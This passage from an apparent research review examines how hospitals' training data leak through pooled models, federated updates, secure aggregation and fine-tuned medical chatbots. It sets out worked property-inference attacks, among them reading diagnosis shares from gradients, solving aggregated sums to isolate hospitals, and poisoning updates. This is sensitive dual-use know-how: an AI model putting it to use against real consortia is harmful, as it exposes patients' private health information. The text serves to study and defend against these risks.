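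The false records themselves are easier to recognise, because they combine one property with one outcome far more often than real patients' records do. A consortium could compare the rate of each outcome, by sex, age group and diagnosis, across hospitals and with each hospital's earlier figures. If 30% of one hospital's records were false, the rate in the targeted group would probably stand out. Rates can also differ because a hospital treats sicker patients or records diagnoses differently, so an unusual rate would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove that records were false. Eight false records in a very small group would be much harder to notice, because there would be hardly any genuine patients to compare them with.

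An independent auditor could also compare a random sample of the contributed records with the patients' original charts. This would reveal both invented patients and real patients with altered outcomes. A 5% sample will almost certainly include some false records if there are 300 of them, but the chance of including any is only about 34% if there are eight. For small groups, the auditor would do better to check every record. A third option is to retrain the model without each hospital's data in turn and see whether its predictions for any group change sharply, though this requires an extra training run for each hospital.

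None of the papers tested such checks. Chase and colleagues note that someone who can look at the training data might be able to detect the poisoning, but they considered only whether it could be detected from the model's behaviour. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest using existing defences against poisoning but leave testing them to future work. Secure multi-party computation makes checking harder because it hides each hospital's records, including any false ones, from its partners. The partners would have to run the comparisons inside the secure computation or let an auditor see the records before they go in. Even a perfect audit would not stop a partner who is only curious, because that partner's records are all genuine.

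## Federated training when each hospital's updates can be seen

Hospitals can also train a model together without pooling their records. In *federated learning*, each participant, called a *client*, keeps its own data and sends only *model updates*, the changes it has made to the model's parameters. A hospital shares less this way, but anyone who can see its updates has evidence about that hospital's patients alone, which a finished model trained on every hospital's records does not provide.

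### A round of federated learning

Hospitals that train a model together usually record the same kinds of facts about different patients. *Federated Learning in Edge Computing* (Alhawas and Rassam, 2026) calls this arrangement horizontal federated learning. Training takes place in rounds. *Technical Report* (Liu, Hu and Shu, 2022) describes a round of federated averaging, the most common method, in three steps.

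1. **Send out the model.** The server picks the clients for this round and sends them the current global model, whose parameters are *w*.
2. **Train locally.** Each client *k* trains the model on its own records for several steps. Each step uses some or all of the records and moves the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the model's error on them.
3. **Combine the updates.** Each client sends back Δ*w*ₖ, the difference between its new parameters and *w*. The server averages these differences, giving more weight to clients with more records, and adds the result to the model:

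*w*(new) = *w* + Σ (*n*ₖ/*n*) Δ*w*ₖ,

where *n*ₖ is the number of records that client *k* holds and *n* is the total for the round.

The server can read every Δ*w*ₖ separately, unless the clients use cryptography to hide all but the sum. A client receives only the global model, but gets a new version each round. It can subtract the old version from the new one and remove its own contribution to get the combined update of all the others. If only two hospitals take part, that is exactly the other hospital's update. Someone who has only the finished model has neither the updates nor the intermediate versions. In some federations, clients exchange updates directly instead of through a central server, so any of them could be the attacker.

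### Why distinctive hospitals are exposed

Suppose 20 hospitals of equal size train a model together, and 10% of the patients at each of 19 hospitals have a certain condition. If the share at the last hospital is also 10%, the overall share is 10%. If it is 60%, the overall share is 12.5%. An attacker who studies only the finished model has to detect a difference of 2.5 percentage points, whereas one who sees the last hospital's own updates has to detect a difference of 50 points.

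The second task is much easier, as a comparison with random sampling shows. Telling 10% from 12.5% with 95% accuracy would take about 1,700 records drawn at random from the whole consortium, while telling 10% from 60% would take only eight from the hospital itself. Whoever runs the server can also see which hospital sent each update, and therefore which hospital the result describes.

Removing the senders' names may not solve this. *IntraShuffler* (2026) describes an attack on updates that clients send anonymously and with added noise. The attacker filters out some of the noise, then uses a model trained on similar public data to infer coarse properties of each client's data and to link updates from the same client across rounds. A hospital with an unusual patient mix would probably be among the easiest to track.

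Clustered federated learning groups similar clients and trains a separate model for each group. This should give distinctive hospitals a model that suits their patients, but it also hides each hospital among fewer others. If the share of patients with some property changes from 10% to 60% at one hospital in a group of four equal hospitals, the group's share moves by 12.5 points, compared with 2.5 points among 20 equal hospitals. The grouping itself can also leak information. If it becomes known that a hospital shares a group with a well-known HIV clinic, this suggests that their patients may be similar. Both risks are inferred from how the method works rather than shown by experiment.

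### What one participant can learn from the others

Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) showed in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* that a participant can infer properties of other participants' data from the updates. Their passive attacker takes part in training as normal and saves each version of the global model. The attacker also holds records with and without the targeted property.

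For each saved version of the model, the attacker computes the updates that a batch with the property and a batch without it would produce. A batch is the small set of records used in one training step. After enough rounds, the attacker has many labelled updates and trains a classifier to tell the two kinds apart, then runs the other participants' updates through it. Training the classifier took less than a minute on average, because the attacker computes single updates instead of training hundreds of shadow models from scratch.

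The basic test had two participants. The table gives the results as AUC, the probability that a batch with the property gets a higher score than a batch without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

| Data | Task of the joint model | Inferred property | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | Sex | Person is Black | 1.0 |
| Photographs of faces | Sex | Person wears glasses | 0.94 |
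| Photographs of faces | Type of eyewear | Person is Asian | 0.91 |
| Reviews by students | Favourable or not | Sex of the author | 0.98 |
| Reviews of doctors | Score | Specialty of the doctor | almost 1 |

The 17,938 reviews of doctors, covering ten specialties, are the closest to medical data. A language model of this kind stores a list of numbers for every word in its vocabulary, and a training step changes only the lists for words in the batch. The update therefore reveals which words the other participant's reviews contained. "Depression" pointed to reviews of psychiatrists and "mammogram" to reviews of radiologists.

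Leaked vocabulary can't explain the perfect score for race, because the model was trained on photographs. Race was also almost completely uncorrelated with sex, which the model was trained to predict. When Melis and colleagues examined the joint model, they found that its early layers grouped the photographs by race and only the later layers grouped them by sex, so the model had learned to separate features that it didn't need for its task. Finished models tend to leak less about unrelated properties, as Zhang and colleagues found with pooled health records, but a hospital can't assume that an unrelated property is safe once others can see its updates.

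The test was easy in one important way, because half of the target's batches consisted entirely of records with the property and the other half contained none. A real hospital's batches would all be mixtures, and the attacker would want to know whether the share was 10% or 60%. Melis and colleagues also tested mixed batches. When half the photographs in a batch showed a particular person, the attack could detect that person's face with an AUC above 0.8 for three of five people. It could detect a particular reviewer with an AUC above 0.95 when only 30% of the reviews were theirs. Both experiments still tested only whether the person's data was present, not how much of the batch it made up. To judge a participant's whole dataset, Melis and colleagues suggest averaging the classifier's scores over all rounds.

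#### Timing

An attacker who sees a model's updates in order can tell when data with a particular property was used, whereas a finished model combines everything it has learned. Melis and colleagues trained a model on photographs of groups of people, and included photographs in which everyone had the same sex only between steps 500 and 1,500. The attacker's scores clearly rose at the start of this period and fell at the end. In another test, a new participant whose photographs all showed one person joined in round 250, and the attacker's AUC immediately rose from around 0 to almost 1.

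In the same way, a hospital that keeps retraining a shared model on new patients could reveal when an outbreak began or when it opened an addiction clinic. *FL-TIA* (Sandeepa, Siniarski and colleagues, 2023) also treats changes in the model over time as a source of information about changes in private data. As with pooled data, a hospital that joins late is easier to single out, because a property that appears just after it joins probably comes from its patients.

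#### The active attack

An active attacker changes what the joint model learns by adding a second output to a local copy of the model and training that copy to recognise the targeted property alongside its main task. The resulting updates push the joint model towards representing records with the property differently from those without it, which makes the other participants' updates for the two kinds of record easier to tell apart.

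Melis and colleagues tested this attack by trying to detect one person's photographs in a single batch, and it became more accurate as the attacker gave the second task more weight. The test involved only two participants, and the effect would presumably be weaker among 20. The other participants would have little reason to suspect anything, because the attacker sends no malformed messages and adds no false records.

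#### More participants

The property becomes harder to detect as more participants' updates are added together. With photographs of faces, AUC was still around 0.8 with 12 participants, but declined with more. With reviews, it stayed high for many authors even with 30 participants, probably because some people use unusual combinations of words. In these tests, only the attacker and the target had any records with the property, which made the target as distinctive as possible.

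Those results came from participants who shared an update after every batch. In federated averaging, each participant trains on its whole dataset before sharing an update, so its updates reveal less. Melis and colleagues tested this with three and five participants, one of whom had a dataset in which 80% of the photographs showed the same person. The attack detected two of the four people they tried.

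All these figures are for an attacker who is a participant. A curious server that receives each hospital's update separately does not get it mixed with the others, however many hospitals take part, so its position is closer to that of the attacker in the two-party tests. Simple precautions did little in those tests. Sharing only 10% of each update reduced the AUC for inferring an author's home region from 0.93 to 0.84, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, made the attack slightly stronger.

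#### The replication

*Unveiling Privacy Risks* repeated and extended these attacks in TensorFlow Federated and confirmed that they work without any tampering. The attacks were most effective in the first rounds, when the updates are largest. They were also more effective when the property was rare, because rare properties produced a greater contrast in the weights. Melis and colleagues, however, had found that their attack on student reviews improved as training went on. Both findings can hold because an early update can reveal more than a late one while the attacker still gains from collecting both.

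The second finding is more worrying for a hospital because it suggests that patients with uncommon conditions may be the easiest to detect, and disclosure often harms these patients most.

### Reading the share of a diagnosis from the last layer

The server may not even need a classifier if it wants to know how many of a hospital's patients have the condition that the model diagnoses. Suppose the model gives each patient a probability

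*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*z* + *b*)),

where *z* depends on the patient's record and *b*, the *bias* of the last layer, is a single number that raises or lowers everyone's probability. Let *y* be 1 for patients who have the condition and 0 for the others. The usual measure of error is −ln *p* for a patient with the condition and −ln(1 − *p*) for one without. In both cases, its derivative with respect to *b* is *p* − *y*.

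Averaging over all the hospital's records gives the bias gradient, *g*. The average of *y* is the share of patients with the condition, so

*g* = average *p* − share, and therefore share = average *p* − *g*.

The server can work out *g* from the update. If the hospital takes one training step on all its records, the bias *b* changes by −η*g*, where η is the learning rate, which the server normally knows. If η is 0.1 and the bias falls by 0.04, then *g* is 0.4. An untrained model gives probabilities near 50%, so the share of patients with the condition is about 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, or 10%. At a hospital where 60% of patients had the condition, the bias would have risen by 0.01.

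Later in training, the average prediction itself depends on the share, because patients with the condition get higher predictions. The server can correct for this by running the current model on a few labelled records of its own. If the average prediction is *p*₁ for patients with the condition and *p*₀ for those without, then

share = (*p*₀ − *g*) / (1 − *p*₁ + *p*₀).

With *p*₁ = 0.70, *p*₀ = 0.05 and *g* = −0.055, the share is 0.105/0.35 = 30%. An error of 0.01 in *g* shifts this estimate by about three percentage points. The denominator shrinks as the model improves, so with *p*₁ = 0.95 and *p*₀ = 0.01 the same error would shift the estimate by about 17 points.

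#### Several local steps

Hospitals normally take many training steps before sending an update, and the server receives only the total change. Suppose the true share is 10% and the hospital takes three steps, with average predictions of 50%, 40% and 32% at the start of each. The gradients are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.22, which average about 0.31. An estimate based on predictions staying at 50% would put the share at 19%, nearly double the true figure.

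However, the server has the model from both the start and the end. If the average prediction after the last step is 26%, the midpoint between start and end is 38%, and the estimate becomes 7%. Chen and Vikalo (2024), in *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning*, use such a midpoint as a first guess. They then simulate the steps in between, compare the simulated final model with the real one, and adjust the guess until the two match.

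They tested this on four collections of everyday images, none of them medical, and measured how many of the labels in a client's batches the server recovered. With an untrained model and one local epoch (a unit of local training), the server recovered at least 99.6% of the labels. With ten local epochs, it recovered at least 90%. The recovery rate fell to about 80% once the model's own accuracy reached 80%. This agrees with the formula above and with the replication's finding that early rounds leak most.

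Skewed data did not protect the clients. Chen and Vikalo divided one image collection among ten clients in several ways, from fairly even to very uneven. Their attack recovered 93% of the labels in the most even division and 96% in the most uneven one. Three older methods did worse on uneven data, and one fell from 82% accuracy to 45%. A hospital that tested its exposure with an older method could have wrongly concluded that its unusual patients made it safe. The attack worked almost as well when the server had five records of its own per class as when it had 100.

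#### Estimating the whole mix

*Decaf* (Dai, Zhou and Fu, 2024) directly estimates the share of each class in a client's data. The server trains the global model on a few labelled records, as few as two per class, one class at a time, to see how each class changes the last layer. It rules out any class the client doesn't have, because the part of the last layer for that class never changes in a positive direction without records from it. It then looks for the mixture of the remaining classes' changes that best reproduces the client's update.

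They tested the attack on five datasets, including one of skin cancer images. When the client had records from every class, the largest error for any class was consistently below five percentage points. The attack also always identified the missing classes correctly. Berthold's estimates of the share of women behind finished census models were typically off by about ten points. The data and targets differ, but the gap suggests how much a server gains from seeing the updates. An earlier attack, *PPA*, could infer only a client's most common classes and, according to Dai and colleagues, required the server to change how it combined the updates.

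These methods reveal only the share of each label, so a model that diagnoses pneumonia exposes the share of pneumonia patients but not the share of women. Some of the methods also work only in artificial conditions. *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy* (2024) points out that one early approach succeeds only if the client computed its update from a single record, which no hospital would do.

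The server can also use label inference to protect honest clients. In *FRIDA* (Recasens, Horváth and colleagues, 2024), the server infers each client's label shares to catch participants who send disguised noise as their updates and benefit from the joint model without training on any data. This works only if the server can inspect each client's update, so a consortium that hides the updates to protect its patients also makes cheating harder to detect.

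### When the client is a single patient

A client can be a patient's phone or watch instead of a hospital. Domingo-Ferrer concedes that property inference may expose an individual in this case. There is then no distinction between property inference and attribute inference, because all the client's data come from one person.

*Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models* (Al-Ali, Ghavamipour and colleagues, 2025) tests the idea on speech recognition. A phone adapts a shared speech recogniser to its owner's voice and sends the new weights to the server, while the recording stays on the phone. The server uses these weights to try to infer facts about the speaker, including whether they have dysarthria, a speech disorder that can result from cerebral palsy or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal nerve disease.

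The attacker first adapts the shared model to public recordings of people whose attributes are known, one recording at a time. Each adapted model has at most hundreds of millions of weights, stored in blocks. The attacker reduces each block to four numbers: its mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum. For the recogniser Whisper, this leaves 1,916 numbers. The attacker averages these lists separately for speakers with and without dysarthria, then checks which average is closer to the target's list. The table shows how often the attack was right for three recognisers. Guessing would be right about half the time.

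| Inferred attribute | Wav2Vec2 | HuBERT | Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–24 or 35–44 | 100% | 97% | 94% |
| Native or foreign accent | 100% | 80% | 93% |
| Dysarthria or not | 59% | 76% | 81% |
| Calm or angry | 52% | 67% | 83% |
| Happy or sad | 50% | 54% | 75% |
| Male or female | 64% | 63% | 46% |

These results required only one recording per speaker. The figures for dysarthria are less certain than those for accent because they come from only 15 speakers, eight of whom had the disorder. The speakers in this test also read different sentences, so some of the difference between the groups may be due to what they read rather than how they spoke.

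The attack could hardly detect sex, which is surprising because sex is usually obvious from a voice. Al-Ali and colleagues think this is because the recognisers had already been trained on plenty of male and female voices, so neither required much adjustment, whereas an unfamiliar voice requires a larger and more distinctive change. They tested this by training Wav2Vec2 on 137 extra recordings covering ten accents. Before the extra training, the attack identified each accent at least 90% of the time. Afterwards, it identified none more than 20% of the time.

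This suggests that including patients with speech disorders in the initial training data could be a simple precaution, and it would probably make the recogniser more useful to them as well. But it may protect only the groups that the developer thought of. In a further test with five accents that Wav2Vec2 had not been trained on, the attack again recognised all five with high accuracy. The study did not test whether the precaution works for dysarthria.

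Movement data are similarly personal. In *Private Data Leakage in Federated Human Activity Recognition for Wearable Healthcare Devices*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied models that recognise activities such as walking from wearable sensors. People walk so differently that a model trained on one person gave consistently high confidence on that person's data but only occasionally on someone else's. A curious server could use this difference to tell whether a recording belonged to a particular client, with up to 92% accuracy. This is membership inference, and it requires the server to already have some recordings known to be the target's, but it shows how strongly a model trained on one person's data can reflect that person.

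### Clients that tamper with the training

A dishonest hospital in a federation can train on false records, just as a dishonest partner can add them to a pool, and it may have more influence than it would in a pool. With 20 equal hospitals, the server divides each update by 20 when averaging. A hospital can cancel this by multiplying its update by 20 before sending it, a tactic that Liu, Hu and Shu describe for attackers who want to plant hidden behaviour in a model. The checks used on pooled data are also unavailable, because neither the server nor an auditor normally sees a hospital's records.

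The server can instead look for unusual updates and give them less weight, but an honest hospital with unusual patients also sends unusual updates. Liu, Hu and Shu warn that such filters can mistake these updates for attacks, which makes the joint model less accurate. The hospitals that lose the most privacy in a federation could therefore also be the ones whose patients the joint model serves worst.

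Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Learning for Tabular Data*, developed a tampering attack to infer properties. The malicious client wants to know what people in a certain class are like, such as the ages and incomes of customers who default on loans, but has few or no records of them. It trains a generator, a network that turns random numbers into artificial records. The generator learns from the current global model's predictions to produce records that the model assigns to the target class.

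The client then adds some of these artificial records to its own training data. This distorts the joint model and leads the other clients' training to distinguish the target class more sharply, so their updates reveal more about it. After enough rounds, the attacker reads the distribution of age or income from the generated records. Wu and colleagues tested the attack on two financial datasets and report that it recovered considerable information, particularly about the columns that most influenced the model's predictions.

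A hospital without any HIV patients could try the same method to learn about HIV patients elsewhere. It would learn about the class as a whole, unless only one other hospital had such patients. The generated records also reflect what the model has learned as typical of the class, which may differ from the real mix. Melis and colleagues made a related criticism of similar attacks on images, arguing that a generated face looks like a typical member of its class and that there is no evidence the attack can tell training photographs from others of the same kind. This limitation matters less to an attacker who wants only a distribution.

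Parties can also hold different facts about the same people. For example, a hospital may have their diagnoses and an insurer their claims. *ProVFL* describes a property inference attack for this arrangement. Each party can use the intermediate results they exchange during training to try to learn how common a property is in the other's columns.

### How close the tests come to real hospitals

None of these experiments used updates from a working federation of hospitals, and few of the property inference tests used medical data. Research on medical images mostly concerns a different attack, which tries to reconstruct the images themselves. Das, Amini and Wu simulated a federation using public collections of skin cancer photographs, chest X-rays and brain scans (*In-depth Analysis of Privacy Threats in Federated Learning for Medical Data*, 2024). They report that an attacker who intercepts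 a client's updates can accurately reconstruct its images, and that adding random noise did not always prevent this. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes an attack in which a malicious client generated images resembling other clients' medical images.

Reconstruction is a greater threat than property inference, because an attacker who can read the records can also count them. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) describes an attack that recovered exact passages from a single averaged update covering 128 sentences of private email. The passages included names, phone numbers and a mention of a doctor's appointment. The model was small by current standards, at 160 million parameters, and the data were emails rather than medical records. Even so, a hospital that trains a language model on clinical notes should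 not assume that averaging over many sentences hides them.

Reconstruction attacks do not show how well an attacker could estimate a hospital's patient mix when the records stay hidden. Experiments with simulated clients are a poor guide, because researchers usually create the clients by splitting one dataset at random or by a formula. Real hospitals differ in many ways, which might mislead an attacker whose own records come from elsewhere, or might make each hospital's updates easier to recognise.

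The Texas discharge records that Suri and colleagues used would allow a more realistic test, because each of the 441 hospitals could be a client that trains on its actual patients' records.

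## Federated training when only the sum of the updates can be seen

Attacks on individual updates fail if the server never sees an individual update. *Secure aggregation* is a cryptographic method that gives the server only the sum of the hospitals' updates, which is all it needs to compute the next global model.

### How the masks cancel

Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, the mask. One hospital adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. Suppose the updates of hospitals A, B and C to one parameter are 2, 3 and 4. The masks are 50 for A and B, 20 for A and C, and 70 for B and C. The hospitals send:

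A: 2 + 50 + 20 = 72

B: 3 − 50 + 70 = 23

C: 4 − 20 − 70 = −86

The server adds these numbers and gets 9, the true sum, because each mask is added once and subtracted once. Real systems use a separate mask for each parameter and let the numbers wrap around at a fixed maximum, like the hours on a clock, so a masked update looks random. If a hospital loses its connection midway, the masks it shared with the others no longer cancel. *FedPoP* (2025) describes the usual remedy, in which the hospitals exchange encrypted pieces of their secrets beforehand so that the server can remove the unmatched masks.

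The masks hide which hospital contributed what, but the server still sees the sum. If the hospitals train a language model on clinical notes, the server may still learn that some of the notes mention HIV, but not which hospital they came from. Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, point out that the formal guarantee is only that the server learns nothing beyond the sum, which puts no limit on what the sum itself reveals. *FPLIER* (2026) describes a biomedical method that relies on secure aggregation, and therefore reports experiments to find out which settings seem safe.

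### Solving for each hospital

Now suppose that only two of the three hospitals take part in each round, and that their updates stay the same. The server sees three sums:

A + B = 5

B + C = 7

A + C = 6

The three pairwise sums, A + B = 5, A + C = 6 and B + C = 7, add up to 18. That total includes each hospital's update twice, so A + B + C = 9. Subtracting each pair's sum from 9 gives A = 2, B = 3 and C = 4. The server therefore has all three updates, even though the masks worked perfectly in every round.

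*Securing Secure Aggregation* (So, Güler and colleagues, 2021) uses the same pattern of pairs as an example and proves a general version. If the server picks a fixed fraction of *N* clients at random each round, it can almost certainly solve for every client's update after *N* rounds, provided the updates don't change. Real updates do change, but less and less as training nears its end. In the paper's experiment, 40 clients trained a model on handwritten digits, with eight taking part in each round. Once the model had settled, the server could recover the clients' individual models with very little error.

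### PROLIN

An attacker can infer one property of each client without recovering the client's whole update. Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023), in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, introduced PROLIN, which solves for a single number per client instead. The attacking server follows the training protocol honestly, so the clients cannot detect the attack.

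1. In each round, the server trains a classifier to recognise updates with the property, using updates computed from its own records, much as Melis and colleagues did. The classifier is a logistic regression, so it gives every update a score that is a weighted sum of the numbers in the update.
2. The server applies the same weights to the sum of the clients' updates. Because the score is linear, *g*(A + B) = *g*(A) + *g*(B), so the result is the total of the participants' scores.
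3. The server looks for the average score *s*ᵢ of each client *i* that best explains the totals *G*ᵣ from all rounds *r*. It does this by minimising

   Σᵣ *v*ᵣ (*G*ᵣ − Σᵢ *s*ᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ *s*ᵢ²,

   where the inner sum runs over the clients that took part in round *r*, and *v*ᵣ gives more weight to rounds in which the classifier worked well. With λ = 0 and equal weights, this is ordinary least squares. A positive λ turns it into *ridge regression*, which pulls the scores towards zero. That makes them slightly biased but much less erratic when the sums are few or noisy.
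4. From its own records, the server knows how scores with and without the property are distributed in each round. It chooses the yes-or-no answer for each client that makes the scores most likely, while keeping them close to the totals from step 2 and the averages from step 3.

The 2, 3 and 4 in the three-hospital example could stand for scores. If updates with the property typically scored 4 and those without it 2.5, the server would conclude that only hospital C has the property.

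*Gradient Disaggregation* (2021), the main competing method, reconstructs each client's whole average update before a classifier examines it. Even a small image network has tens of thousands of parameters, and the reconstruction errors across them can add up.

Kerkouche and colleagues compared the two methods on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (everyday objects). In the main tests, 50 clients trained a model over 300 rounds, with ten chosen at random for each round. Five of the 50 had the property, which was either holding a target record or sabotaging the model in one of two ways. The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged clients that have the property with the share of clients with the property that are flagged. A perfect attack scores 100%, and flagging all 50 clients would score 18%.

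PROLIN's lowest reported score in any scenario is 69%, compared with 56% for the rival. The rival sometimes had a higher peak. In one test with a target record, it reached 83% in round 20 but then dropped quickly, while PROLIN was steadier and peaked at 79% in round 120. An attacker who doesn't know which round to trust would probably prefer the steadier method. The rival also detected one kind of sabotage perfectly on CIFAR-10, where PROLIN reached 76%. But when the number of clients rose from 50 to 100 and then 200, the rival's score in a similar test fell from 100% to 69% and then 21%, while PROLIN's fell less. PROLIN generally needed about twice as many rounds as there were clients.

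### From yes-or-no answers to proportions

None of these tests involved a property ratio. They also make the attack on a target record look stronger than it would be on larger datasets, because each client in the CIFAR-10 tests had only 25 or 50 images. One record matters less in a larger dataset, and the attack became weaker as the datasets grew. But a larger dataset does little to hide a property ratio. If 60% of a hospital's 10,000 patients are women, that affects its average update as much as it would in a dataset of 50, and with less random variation.

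The approach should work for the share of patients with the diagnosis that the model predicts, because the formula that computes this share from the last layer is linear in the bias gradient. The server can therefore apply it to a sum of gradients and get a sum of shares. Suppose three hospitals of equal size take part in pairs, and the average shares are 15% for A and B, 40% for B and C, and 35% for A and C. Solving as before gives 10% for A, 20% for B and 60% for C. A hospital's share also stays the same during training while its update changes, so equations for the shares should be more consistent across rounds than equations for the updates. Taking many local steps between updates would make the estimates less exact. Kerkouche and colleagues did not try this.

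The experiment that comes closest to inferring a proportion is in *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* by Pejó, Tótth and Biczók (2020). They randomised a share of each participant's labels, from all for the worst participant to none for the best. The server then tried to rank the participants using only the combined model. Each participant in a round gained a point if the model improved more than in the round before, lost a point if it improved less than in the round after, and lost another if it did not improve at all. After 100 rounds, the ranking matched the true order better than chance in all 12 set-ups, which had 5, 25 or 100 participants, but it was less accurate with more participants. This scoring would not work for most facts about patients, because wrong labels directly harm the model but a high share of women, for example, need not.

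All these methods require the server to know who took part in each round. It usually does, because it picks the participants. Hiding their names may not be enough, since *Gradient Disaggregation* shows that a server can use the sums and records of how often each client participated to work out who took part.

### Who takes part, and when

If all three hospitals take part in every round, the server receives the same equation each time, A + B + C = 9, so PROLIN cannot solve for A, B and C individually. Pejó and colleagues call full participation the simplest remedy, though it requires more communication. It is realistic for 20 hospitals with permanent connections, but not for millions of phones.

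When a hospital misses a round, the change in the sum can expose its update. If hospital C is absent and the sum drops from 9 to 5, the server can infer that C's update is about 4. A consortium can prevent this by cancelling any round in which a hospital is missing. Even when every hospital takes part, the combined model alone can reveal when records with some property first appear, as the survey *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026) notes.

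A consortium too large for everyone to join every round can divide its members into fixed groups that take turns. As a compromise, So and colleagues also propose that the server combine several small batches of clients per round, with the members of each batch always taking part together. The server can then isolate a batch's sum but never one member's update. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 120 clients, 12 of whom took part in each round.

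| How the server picks clients | Fewest clients whose sum it can isolate | Accuracy, similar data | Accuracy, dissimilar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1 | 64.6% | 45.2% |
| Batches of 3 | 3 | 64.8% | 47.2% |
| Batches of 6 | 6 | 65.0% | 46.4% |
| Fixed groups of 12 | 12 | 55.7% | 37.7% |

Batches did not reduce accuracy in these tests. Fixed groups reduced it by seven to nine points, because each client was unavailable 10% to 50% of the time and one absence cancelled the whole group's turn. Hospitals are more reliable than phones. If each hospital were available 99% of the time, a group of 12 would be complete in 89% of rounds, so fixed groups would probably reduce accuracy much less in a hospital consortium.

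A batch still offers a distinctive hospital only limited cover because, as in clustered federated learning, it has few others to hide among.

Some systems let the server request sums over subsets of its choice, so it doesn't have to wait for participation to change. *FedAttr* (Zhang, Guo and Huang, 2026) uses this to catch clients who break licence terms by training on documents that contain a hidden watermark. For each client, the server obtains five sums that include the client and five that do not, then estimates the client's update from the difference between their averages. When ten clients fine-tuned a language model with three billion parameters, the method identified all three offenders within five rounds, with no false positives. Detection fell to 67% when the clients' data differed strongly, so the method might work less well for hospitals.

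A curious server could look for other properties in the same way. Zhang, Guo and Huang calculate that each estimate leaks little, but their analysis covers what the documents' owner learns from one estimate. The server holds 100 sums per round, all drawn from the same ten unknown updates, so ordinary algebra would almost certainly recover every update exactly. A consortium should therefore let the server compute only one sum per round.

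### How many hospitals are enough

With two hospitals, secure aggregation protects neither from the other, because each can subtract its own update from the sum. Among three hospitals, any two that cooperate can recover the third's update in the same way. Elkordy and colleagues therefore count only the participants who are not working with the attacker. If one company owns three of the five hospitals in a consortium, each of the other two is protected from that company only by the other's update.

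In larger groups, the other hospitals' updates act as noise. Elkordy and colleagues proved that if all clients draw their data from the same distribution, one round reveals at most about

(*d*/2) · log₂(*N*/(*N* − 1))

bits about a client's update, plus a smaller term that also shrinks as *N* grows. Here *N* is the number of clients and *d* is the number of independent directions in which the updates vary. The limit is half a bit per direction with two clients and 0.04 bits with 20. It also grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Random participation exposes each client in fewer rounds but hides it among fewer others, and under this formula the two effects roughly cancel. The formula does not show the advantage of full participation, which is that the server can't separate the clients by solving equations.

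In tests with 2 to 50 clients on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the measured leakage fell roughly as predicted. With more than 20 clients and federated averaging, one round revealed less than 0.1% of the information in a client's dataset. A CIFAR-10 client's 1,000 images contained about 1.4 million bits, so 0.1% is 1,400 bits. A hospital's share of women, to the nearest percentage point, can be recorded in fewer than seven bits. The measurement does not show whether the leaked bits include that share, so it can't rule out property inference.

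Leakage also fell with more clients when their data differed, but this does not guarantee that the most unusual client is safe. *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (2024) stresses that the formula describes average leakage, not the worst case. In a worst-case example from Elkordy and colleagues, one client changes parameters that no other client changes, so the sum contains that part of its update unaltered, however many clients take part. They consider this unlikely in practice, but it seems more likely with clinical notes, where only one hospital may use the name of a rare disease.

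*Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes revealing the sum for a parameter only if enough clients have changed it. But to count those clients, the server has to see which parameters each one changed. In the kind of language model that Melis and colleagues attacked, this would show which words each hospital's notes contain. The method could therefore reveal the property that a hospital wanted to hide.

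Adding more hospitals does not protect against a server that violates the training protocol. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) describes attacks by such a server that work regardless of the number of clients. Kerkouche and colleagues reply that clients can use cryptographic checks to verify that the server has not manipulated the model. These checks require extra computing and would not stop PROLIN, because its server follows the protocol.

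## Medical chatbots fine-tuned on patient conversations

A chatbot gives an attacker more direct evidence than a risk score or a model update, because it can write new text that resembles its training data. If a hospital trains a chatbot on patient conversations, an attacker can ask it to invent a few hundred patients and count how many are women.

A chatbot is a language model, which estimates the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. It writes by repeatedly picking a token and adding it to the text. Developers first train a base model on an enormous amount of general text. A hospital can then *fine-tune* the model by continuing the training on its own, much smaller dataset. The hospital's patient mix can enter the model at this stage.

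### What the chatbot learns to write

Suppose each record consists of a patient's message *x* and a doctor's answer *y*. In *question-answering mode*, the model learns to predict only the doctor's answer, so training minimises

−log P(*y* | *x*).

In *chat-completion mode*, the model learns to predict the whole conversation, including the patient's message. Training then minimises

−log P(*x*, *y*) = −log P(*x*) − log P(*y* | *x*).

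The extra term, −log P(*x*), is smallest when the model assigns high probability to the hospital's typical patient messages. If women wrote 70% of the messages, the term is lowest when the model writes as a woman in about 70% of the messages it generates. Question-answering mode lacks this term, but the answers still contain some information about the patients, since a doctor who mentions ovaries is probably writing to a woman.

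Question-answering mode suits a chatbot that replies to patients. Chat-completion mode suits a tool that helps both patients and doctors to write their messages.

### Counting faces from an image generator

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Property Inference Attacks Against GANs*, introduced the counting method with image generators. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns random numbers into images, while a second network learns to tell those images from real ones. Training pushes the generator towards images that the second network mistakes for real, so a generator trained mostly on men's faces should produce mostly men's faces. The attacker collects generated images, uses a classifier to label each face male or female, and reports the share of men. The attack needs neither shadow models nor access to the generator's parameters.

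Zhou and colleagues trained 40 generators on celebrity photographs in which between 30% and 70% of the people were men. With 20,000 generated images per generator, their estimates of the share of men in the training photographs were off by 2.4 percentage points on average. The error was 2.9 points for the share of high earners in generated census records, but 9.7 points for the share of young people in photographs of Asian faces.

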